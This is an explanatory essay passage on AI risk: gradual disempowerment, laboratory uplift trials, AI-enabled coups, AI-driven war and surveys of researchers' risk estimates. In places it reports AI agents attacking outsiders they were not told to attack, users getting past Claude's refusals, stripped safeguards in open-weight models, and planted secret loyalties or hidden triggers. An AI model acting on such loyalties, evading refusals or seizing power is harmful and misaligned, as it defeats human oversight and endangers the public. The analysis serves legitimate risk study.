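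*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to expect democracies to restrain AI companies, since they already fail to control economic power. The history of tobacco suggests otherwise, since many democracies eventually restricted smoking and cigarette advertising despite the industry's lobbying. But this took decades, during which governments depended on their voters in the usual ways.

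Owners are in a stronger position than workers, because they keep an income when wages fall. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) surveys proposals to make everyone an owner, either by giving each citizen a stake in capital or through a public investment fund that shares out its returns. These proposals would address poverty directly, but Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical reason to doubt that ownership would preserve influence. England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example supports the claim that owners can lose relative power during rapid growth, but it is weaker support for the rest of the scenario, because the entrepreneurs who gained power were also human.

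If only a few people owned the AI companies, most people might lose control even though humanity as a whole would not. That outcome resembles a deliberate seizure of power by people.

### Assistants that take their users' side

If everyone had a loyal and highly capable AI assistant, it could read laws too complex for people to understand, expose manipulation and negotiate for its user. Kulveit and colleagues propose such AI delegates, among other measures, but argue that loyalty to individual users would not be enough, because each system could follow its instructions correctly while humans gradually lost influence over society as a whole.

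Suppose two rival companies each have an AI chief executive that meets the board every week. The meetings keep the AI's decisions close to what the directors want, but slow the company down. If both companies keep the meetings, each earns $10 million. If only one drops them, it earns $12 million and its rival earns $5 million. If both drop them, each earns $7 million.

A company earns more without the meetings whatever its rival does, so an assistant told to maximise its profit would recommend dropping them. If both companies did so, each would earn less than if both had kept the meetings, and their directors would have less control. A $3 million fine for dropping the meetings would reverse the advice. A company that dropped them would then get $9 million, instead of the $10 million it would get by keeping them, if its rival kept them, and $4 million instead of $5 million if its rival didn't.

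Loyal assistants might help their users see this and agree on the fine. The objection is strong here, since better advice and help with negotiating should make cooperation easier than it is today. But the fine would do little if companies in other countries didn't face it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value people give up under a restriction, the more they gain by evading it.

### Opposition

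Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for imagining a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In their scenario, he writes, every feedback makes the problem worse. Real societies also produce opposing feedback, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. The expectation of very advanced AI could cause a major social upheaval before such AI exists.

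This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it describes the paper less fairly. The paper discusses strikes, protests and revolution, though mainly to explain why AI would weaken them. Jedlička expects more possible futures than the gradual scenarios allow for, including reversals and sudden breaks, but he does not conclude that people would win. Critch's third version already includes some opposition. People ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments see no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

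The timing of any resistance would therefore matter. Workers who strike while an employer still needs them can win concessions. Once AI can do their jobs, they have to rely on votes, public sympathy or force.

### The point of no return

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said people might eventually be unable to undo these changes because they would have no alternative to the AI systems they relied on, and because the systems would be powerful enough to stop them. It is unclear when either condition would be met. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and warns that people might not detect the loss until they had already ceded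 authority.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a partial framework that rates human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). A low score today is different from a high probability of never recovering. A country whose ministries depend entirely on AI might score badly but recover within a few years if it still trained officials. A country that had closed its training colleges might score better this year but find it harder to recover from a later decline. Sienicki and Sienicki provide no measurements, and they acknowledge that any score involves judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

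Without a threshold, nobody can show whether humanity has passed the point of no return. But parts of the argument can be tested. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's shares, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. If AI spread through most industries for many years and labour's share stayed near 60%, the economic part of the argument would look much weaker.

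### Evidence from conversations with AI

On a smaller scale, Sharma and colleagues tried to measure whether talking to an AI assistant leads people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They used automated tools to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Two of the four authors, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

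The most common severe problem, a serious potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Some users asked for romantic messages to send word for word, sent them, and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but a change in who submitted ratings could explain it.

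The study mostly measures the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person did next. It also provides little evidence about whether humanity is losing control of its institutions, which Sharma and colleagues describe as a more permanent and structural kind of disempowerment. They suggest a link through the workplace. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If those teams win while their human members leave the value judgements to AI, important work could stop reflecting human values before anyone loses a job.

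User ratings suggest a problem of the kind Christiano described. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Developers use human feedback to train their systems, and approval is easier to measure than whether a conversation benefited the user. Sharma and colleagues also found that a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

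## Harm by people who use AI

Several scenarios begin with a deliberate human act, unlike a gradual loss of human influence, which can happen without anyone intending it. A terrorist group might use AI to help make a weapon. A president, a general or the head of an AI company might use it to seize power. Two governments might build it into their armed forces and end up in a war neither wanted.

These scenarios differ in who could stop them. A terrorist is usually an outsider, so AI companies and laboratory suppliers can refuse to help. Someone planning a coup may already run the company or the army, so subordinates or the AI itself would have to refuse. War only partly fits the definition of misuse, because governments choose to arm and give the orders but may not intend the resulting harm.

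### Weapons: novices and experts

Researchers call the help that AI gives an attacker "uplift", and usually measure it against what the same person could do with the internet alone. Much of their work is about biological weapons, because a disease can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it.

Uplift to novices would increase the number of people able to attempt an attack, while uplift to experts would make capable groups more likely to succeed, or their weapons more harmful. Suppose 1,000 novices each have a 0.1% chance of success, and ten expert groups each have a 20% chance. On average, one novice and two expert groups succeed. If AI makes everyone 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the averages rise to 1.4 and 2.8, so the experts account for two-thirds of the increase. These numbers are invented, but they show why testing only novices can't establish how dangerous AI is in this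 field.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test on novices, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence.

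The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) did so. Everyone had expected much higher rates.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
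| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model, though they decided to do this only after the trial. The model's best estimate is that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. The data are compatible with no help or moderate help, but they make a fivefold improvement very unlikely for these users and these AI models.

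One explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, meaning skill people gain from practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how a procedure should look.

Bad advice was another cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. One task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task. The new analysis found that only 29 had a workable plan, which raises the success rate at the practical stage to as much as 41%. Better models can fix bad advice much more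 easily than a lack of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. But they tested the new models' advice, and nobody has yet shown that novices would succeed by following it.

Another article by Mak and other SecureBio scientists, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), draws a stronger conclusion. It argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners. But about 95% of the AI group failed to complete the core sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory.

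An attacker would have to do much more than the participants did. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information from a model one small step on a long path. The attacker must still obtain materials, develop the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at only one of these stages, a successful attack would also become 1.4 times as likely, compared with 3.8 times if it did so at all four. Nobody has measured how much AI helps across the whole path.

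### Newer models and skilled users

On computer-based tasks, AI helps novices far more. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not using them to their full ability. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. These results can't be applied to laboratory work, but they suggest that models may help novices more as people learn to use them.

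Developers also run their own tests before releasing a model. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection compared its Beam model with an existing one, Kimi K3, by asking novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that neither model materially helped the novices. It attributes this cautious wording to the small number of participants and one extreme result, but these are better reasons to leave the question open than to conclude that the models didn't help. The trial also involved no laboratory work and only one virus, so it is weak evidence that newer models are safe.

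There is less evidence about skilled users, but it is more worrying. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites tests in which AI agents beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, thinks AI amplifies existing expertise but does not remove the need for it. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting, gives her view and reports that in September Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some of them found ways around the restrictions after Claude refused. Intent is hard to judge in such cases because legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics.

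People may remove the safeguards built into a model. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models and found that they were comparable in ability to the leading closed ones, and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. RAND therefore recommends several layers of defence: limiting access to dangerous information, screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, monitoring for misuse, and being able to respond to an attack and trace its source. Screening DNA orders would work even if the attacker's AI never refused a question.

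### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack needs no laboratory, so an AI system can use its computer skills to do harm directly. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion and in the UK AI Security Institute's tests already had much of the necessary skill, and they attacked outsiders they had not been told to attack. A criminal could instruct similar agents to carry out such attacks.

The testers had removed the usual filters, so these cases are good evidence of what the models can do but much weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer could get from them. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. But a system remains exposed until the security update is installed, which might take a hospital six months.

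### Seizing power without other people's help

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs officers to pass on his orders and soldiers to carry them out. Afterwards he needs officials and engineers to keep the country running. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than people could replace all of them. A very small group, or even one person, could then take power, including in an established democracy.

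Suppose a coup requires 20 commanders, each of whom has a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that none refuses is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If obedient AI replaces 17 of them, the chance rises to 73%. Real commanders don't decide independently, because each wants to know which side is winning, and one public refusal can encourage others. Human refusal is therefore more likely to stop some coups and less likely to stop others, but an army of obedient machines would remove that obstacle entirely.

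Davidson and his co-authors identify three developments that would make a coup easier:

- Political or military leaders replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The head of an AI project builds systems with a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and act on that loyalty only after the army has deployed them.
- A few officials or executives keep exclusive access to AI that far surpasses people at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use it to build up their power.

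In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson distinguishes three routes to power. In a military coup, plotters take over a state's existing forces. A private group might instead build its own AI-controlled forces. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle checks and balances from within, which Davidson calls autocratisation.

A military coup of this kind is possible only if armies have given machines control of lethal force, and a private army would need factories and equipment that are difficult to hide. Autocratisation needs the least new hardware, because an elected leader could begin with software that monitors opponents and replaces officials who might object. It also requires fewer unfamiliar steps, since elected leaders have weakened courts and the press without AI.

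Today's systems can't run an army or a ministry by themselves, so none of these routes is open now. The argument also depends on the plotters having a large lead, because other companies and governments with similar AI could resist them. Davidson worries about automated AI research because it could speed up progress enough to make a lead of a few months decisive.

### Safeguards against a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes that AI projects write and enforce rules against misuse that also bind their own leaders, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups so that no faction has exclusive access. It also proposes that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one supplier's AI would not affect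 the whole army.

The checks may be difficult to carry out. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) raises the possibility that someone could plant a hidden trigger during training and later use it to control a system that is otherwise unaware of it. Buying systems from several suppliers would limit the damage even if an audit missed the trigger.

Sharing advanced AI also conflicts with efforts to keep it away from terrorists. The conflict is smaller if the systems go to a few vetted bodies, such as a legislature, the courts and independent auditors. These bodies could then match much of a coup leader's analytical advantage, and the public would not have access to an unrestricted model.

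Plotters would be in danger themselves, because they would be relying on AI after removing the people who could have helped them restrain it. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, it might keep the power it had seized, turning a human coup into an AI takeover.

### How AI could lead to war

AI might also make war less likely by helping inspectors monitor arms control agreements and giving leaders better information in a crisis. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) acknowledge these benefits but fear that the dangers of an AI race between the United States and China would outweigh them.

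Part of the danger comes from speed. If one side's AI could plan and carry out an attack in minutes, the other side would have a reason to automate its response. The extreme case is letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several countries have given assurances that they won't allow this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system is a precedent for automating part of the decision, and a weaker country that was falling behind might find the idea attractive. Automation could also make a war larger, because machines that react to each other within seconds can escalate before a leader can stop them.

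AI makes military strength harder to judge as well. Governments can count planes and missiles, but even an AI system's developer has difficulty measuring its abilities. Two rival governments might each conclude that they would win a war. A government might also enter a crisis without realising that its rival had already hacked its weapons.

Finally, a government might attack because it expects to be much weaker later. Some analysts think superintelligent AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The enemy could then no longer deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such methods. Even if he is right, a government that feared losing its deterrent might still strike first.

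For example, suppose two countries each hold half of something worth 100. If they went to war today, each would have an even chance of winning everything but would lose 20 in the fighting. Each could therefore expect 50 − 20 = 30 from war, so both do better by keeping the peace. Now suppose there is a probability *p* that one country will soon gain a large enough lead to take everything. If the other country waits, it can expect 50 × (1 − *p*). This is less than 30 once *p* is above 40%, so the country would do better by fighting now. The likely leader could promise not to exploit its lead, but nobody could enforce that promise afterwards.

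The result depends heavily on the cost of war. At a cost of 45, the country would fight only if *p* were above 90%, and at a cost above 50 it would never choose to fight. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them could be that costly. This is one reason to doubt that either would start a war over AI by bombing the other's data centres. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme instead, and they add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Yet the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, when leaders thought the balance of power was at stake. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

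There is less agreement about whether a race is under way. Rendall and colleagues see little sign in China's public behaviour that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and warn that American talk of a race could provoke one. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard, because a comfortable lead would let it slow down later and spend time on safety. This would work only if China did not attack while it was falling behind and the United States actually gave up part of its lead. Giving up part of a lead would be especially difficult for a country that feared losing the race.

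### Does obedient AI make misuse easier?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a tradeoff in methods that make AI do what people want. These methods reduce the risk that AI will take over, but they also make it a better tool for people with terrible aims, such as a dictator, who would have little use for an AI that ignores orders. The argument is about future AI that would surpass people at every kind of intellectual work and could overpower humanity, although the same tension may exist in a milder form today.

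Making AI obedient could reduce the total risk even if it made misuse more likely. Suppose obedience reduced the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 2% but raised the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1% to 10%. If the two outcomes can't both happen, the total risk would fall from 21% to 12%. Obedience would be worthwhile in this invented case, but most of the remaining risk would come from people misusing AI.

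The most direct objection is that a well-aligned AI need not obey whoever is using it. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, and an AI that gave weight to everyone's interests would not help one person subjugate the rest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this could work in principle, but they point out that users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals, and that a small amount of extra training can remove the refusals. Guerra's results with open-weight models support this. The training techniques also work for any purpose. The researchers who developed constitutional AI, in which a model's training feedback comes from another AI, acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

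A highly capable AI might resist misuse by itself, for example by recognising a coup and refusing to take part, however cleverly someone worded the order. But safety researchers also want people to be able to correct an AI whose aims turn out to be wrong, which would be impossible if it successfully resisted every attempt to change it. If it instead accepted correction from anyone in charge, it would accept it from a dictator too. Making an AI accept only legitimate correction is difficult, and requires someone to decide who may correct it and to stop others from posing as those people.

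Alignment could also be partial. An AI might follow instructions well enough to help with a single devastating attack, but not reliably enough to rule out a takeover, so people would face both risks at once. Or an AI might keep the aims it had at release, even if its developers' wishes later changed. Such a system would be less useful for a long conspiracy, but its aims could come to differ from what people wanted.

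Some measures outside the AI could reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing competition between companies and countries, requiring independent risk assessments before release, making developers liable for harm, and checking who their customers are. None of these makes an AI more obedient, so they avoid the tradeoff. Publishing a model's weights doesn't avoid it. Publication prevents a few people from monopolising the technology and lets independent researchers study its safety, but it also gives everyone else a copy that nobody can take back.

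## What surveys of AI researchers record

Surveys of AI researchers can show whether concern about a takeover or an AI-assisted coup is common in the field or limited to a few outspoken people, though they can't establish whether either will happen. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In its latest round, in December 2024, about half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and 83% had serious concerns about AI spreading false information.

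### Four rounds since 2016

AI Impacts looks up everyone who recently published in certain leading AI conferences and journals and sends its survey to every author whose address it can find, rather than choosing experts by reputation. The first two rounds covered two conferences, and the later ones cover six venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) presented the results of the first round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, presented those of the third.

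AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that the project wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. Removing people who had been invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms that number and calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although the project's 2023 round was much larger.

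| Round | Researchers | Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

High-level machine intelligence means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Over eight years, the wait for it that surveyed AI researchers expected fell from 45 years to 18. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT.

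The last column combines answers to two questions. In 2016 AI Impacts asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It has kept that question, and since 2022 has also asked directly about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording is close to the usual definition of an existential catastrophe. The median answer to both questions was 5% in 2022 and 2023. The 10% for 2024 is the median answer to the direct question.

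Few respondents are simply optimists or pessimists. In 2016 researchers' median estimates were a 20% chance of an extremely good outcome, 25% of a good one, 20% of a neutral one, 10% of a bad one and 5% of an extremely bad one. (These add up to 80% because each figure is a separate median.) Sandkühler and colleagues found that in 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

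### Did concern double?

The median doubled from 5% to 10% between the third and fourth rounds, but the mean rose much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the direct question in 2023, and Portfolio gives 18.3% for 2024.

Medians can jump like this when people answer in round numbers. Suppose 52 of 100 researchers answer 5% and the other 48 answer 10%, so the median is 5%. If three people switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, but the mean rises only from 7.4% to 7.55%.

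Here too, the doubling probably comes mostly from where the middle answer happened to fall, though the data support a modest rise in concern. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51% did when AI Impacts combined the answers to three wordings. With 1,489 answers, the margin of sampling error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the true share could easily be just under half. The two rounds also had different respondents.

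The mean is well above the median because a minority gave high figures. In 2024, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

### Which scenarios worry researchers most

AI Impacts also asks how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. Portfolio gives the share of researchers in the 2024 round who answered "substantial" or "extreme".

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
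|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses; authoritarian rulers control their populations; inequality grows | 69–72% each |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

Most of the scenarios near the top involve people misusing AI, and those closest to misaligned AI are at the bottom. But the ranking doesn't separate probability from severity. Someone may be very concerned about deepfakes because they already exist, and less concerned about a takeover because it seems unlikely within 30 years. AI Impacts reported that for every one of the eleven scenarios in the 2023 survey, including the lowest-ranked, at least a third of respondents thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted.

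Researchers who see these dangers disagree on how fast AI should develop. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Faster and slower paces each got 34%, and the current pace got 29%. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%.

The balance of opinion changes with the question. Tech Brew (2025) covered a survey in which four in ten researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. Someone happy with the current pace could well reject "as quickly as possible", so this result is consistent with AI Impacts' three-way split.

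Newer polls are much smaller. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly 40% wanted companies to slow development of the most advanced systems. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to have a good long-run effect. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same poll, with those who wanted to stop development added to those who wanted to slow it. With 103 respondents, the margin of sampling error is almost ten percentage points, so the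 poll can't show whether opinion has moved since 2024.

Researchers agree much more about safety research. In 2016, 47% of respondents thought the field should give it a higher priority, and in 2024, 72% did. A separate survey of machine learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that 68% thought so. It described AI safety broadly, as work that makes systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so a researcher could support it without believing that AI might end humanity.

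### Why only 3% named existential risk

In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. When asked to describe their concerns in their own words, only about 3% named existential risk as the main one. This looks hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' result that half of researchers put that risk at 10% or more.

Portfolio points out that the two surveys had different samples and methods, and that a researcher can consider an extreme risk more than negligible while worrying more about other problems. For example, someone might think there is a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe this century and a 95% chance that fake videos will disrupt the next election. This person would answer 10% when asked for the probability of catastrophe, but would name fake videos when asked for a main concern. False information also tops AI Impacts'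 own ranking of scenarios.

The question format also affects the answers. People answer an open question with what comes to mind, while AI Impacts asks its respondents for the probability of extinction. Someone who never thinks about extinction will leave it out of an open answer but may still give it 5% when asked directly.

So the results are compatible, but they raise a doubt about the 10%. We might expect someone who fully believed in a one-in-ten chance of human extinction to put it first, because almost nothing else could do as much harm. Perhaps many respondents were thinking of the distant future, or of an outcome in which people survive. Perhaps they also hold the number loosely and have never drawn conclusions from it. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations.

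### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field asked the experts which ideas from safety research they knew and how they responded to common arguments. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other as an agent that people might not be able to control.

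Only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Omohundro's chess robot. Yet 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with ideas like instrumental convergence.

Field suggests that safety researchers begin by explaining the basic concepts. This might help, since people can't evaluate an argument they have never met. But the correlation between knowing these concepts and being concerned could equally arise because people who are already worried read more about the subject. Knowing the argument doesn't always lead to concern, either. Thorstad has studied instrumental convergence in detail and rejects the inference from it to catastrophe. Researchers may also be familiar with an idea without knowing the term for it.

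Researchers have also long disagreed about Good's argument for an explosion of improvement. In AI Impacts' 2016 round, 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 21% put the chance at about even, and 50% thought it unlikely. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reported interviews with 25 leading researchers, who were still divided. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the companies building the most advanced systems. Company staff may know more about what their newest models can do, but they also have more reason to believe their work will change the world.

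### How the wording changes the answers

AI Impacts' most striking framing effect comes from asking some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better than people, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In 2023 it was 69 years later, at 2116 compared with 2047. In 2024 the gap was still 56 years. According to Portfolio, the authors don't know why it is so large.

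*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. Grace accepts in her October 2025 *FAQ* for AI Impacts that researchers' predictions are often inconsistent. She replies that the project deliberately asks about the same thing in several ways and reports the differences, so that readers can see how much the answers depend on the wording of the question.

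The extinction figures are fairly stable by this test. AI Impacts randomly gives each researcher one of three versions of the direct question. In 2023 the median was 5% for the version about the danger from future AI advances in general, 10% for the one about people's inability to control advanced AI, and 5% for the one about AI advances within the next 100 years.

Researchers gave extinction through loss of control a higher probability than extinction through AI in general, which is inconsistent because the first is only one form of the second. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size should give similar answers. Naming a cause seems to have made the danger easier to imagine, as in the conjunction fallacy. Grace allows for this by claiming only that the median researcher puts the overall risk at 5% or more, since a 5%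 risk from one cause or within one century implies at least 5% in total.

Karger and colleagues found a larger framing effect in 2023. They gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower. A reduction of that size would turn an answer of 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

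Grace doubts that AI Impacts' respondents write 5% when they mean something so tiny, because a person who wanted a small whole number would write 0% or 1%. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who haven't, and that as far as she knows this effect has appeared only once. These are good reasons to reject the idea that respondents rounded up, but they are weaker evidence against the possibility that many people have no settled probability in mind and construct one from cues in the question.

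Other critics object that the question is too vague. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine learning researcher Tim van Erven, who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complains that the question doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI could do, or the time frame. He thinks such vague ideas distract from urgent current problems. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should cover this.

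Her reply justifies asking the question, but van Erven is right that we can learn little about any particular scenario from the answers. A researcher who says 10% may be thinking of a takeover, an engineered disease or a gradual loss of influence, and each calls for different defences. Grace acknowledges in the FAQ that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low, because some of them wrote about other outcomes. It is therefore wrong for a headline to report the result as a "10% chance of extinction".

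### Who answers

The response rate for AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers was 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. If worried researchers are more likely to take part, the results will overstate how common worry is.

Self-selected respondents can skew an average, and a survey at Harvard University is an extreme example. Before a public event on AI existential risk, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of AI Impacts' question. The mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023, and the median was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the kind of people who choose to attend, but the organisers had also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and held the event more than two years later.

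AI Impacts tries to prevent this kind of selection. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid participants about $50 so that even people with no interest in the risks had a reason to reply. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so hardly anyone left after seeing the questions about extinction.

Grace's best evidence that a small group of campaigners didn't produce the 5% median comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm, and their median in 2023 was also 5%. Only about 10% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs.

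The 10% median from 2024 is less secure. If researchers who put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% or more were a tenth more likely to reply than everyone else, their 51% share of respondents would correspond to about 49% of the field, and the median would fall below 10%. If they were three times as likely to reply, they would still make up about 26% of the field. A threefold difference would be a very strong bias, and nothing in AI Impacts' checks points to one.

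Some known biases go in the other direction. In 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates of the risk. Women also responded less often and generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the survey population. Some people refuse because they disapprove of the survey. In 2024, AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they had declined. Only 12 of many thousands answered, and two of them mentioned the consequences they expected from such research, such as pressure to slow AI down.

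Grace says the response rate is normal for a survey of this size, though a normal rate doesn't prove that the responses are unbiased. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but predicted about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. The University College London survey had a rate of 4%, and Grace writes that it doesn't appear to report any effort to measure the bias this might cause. She is comparing her own work with a rival's, but the difference in response rates is large and easy to check.

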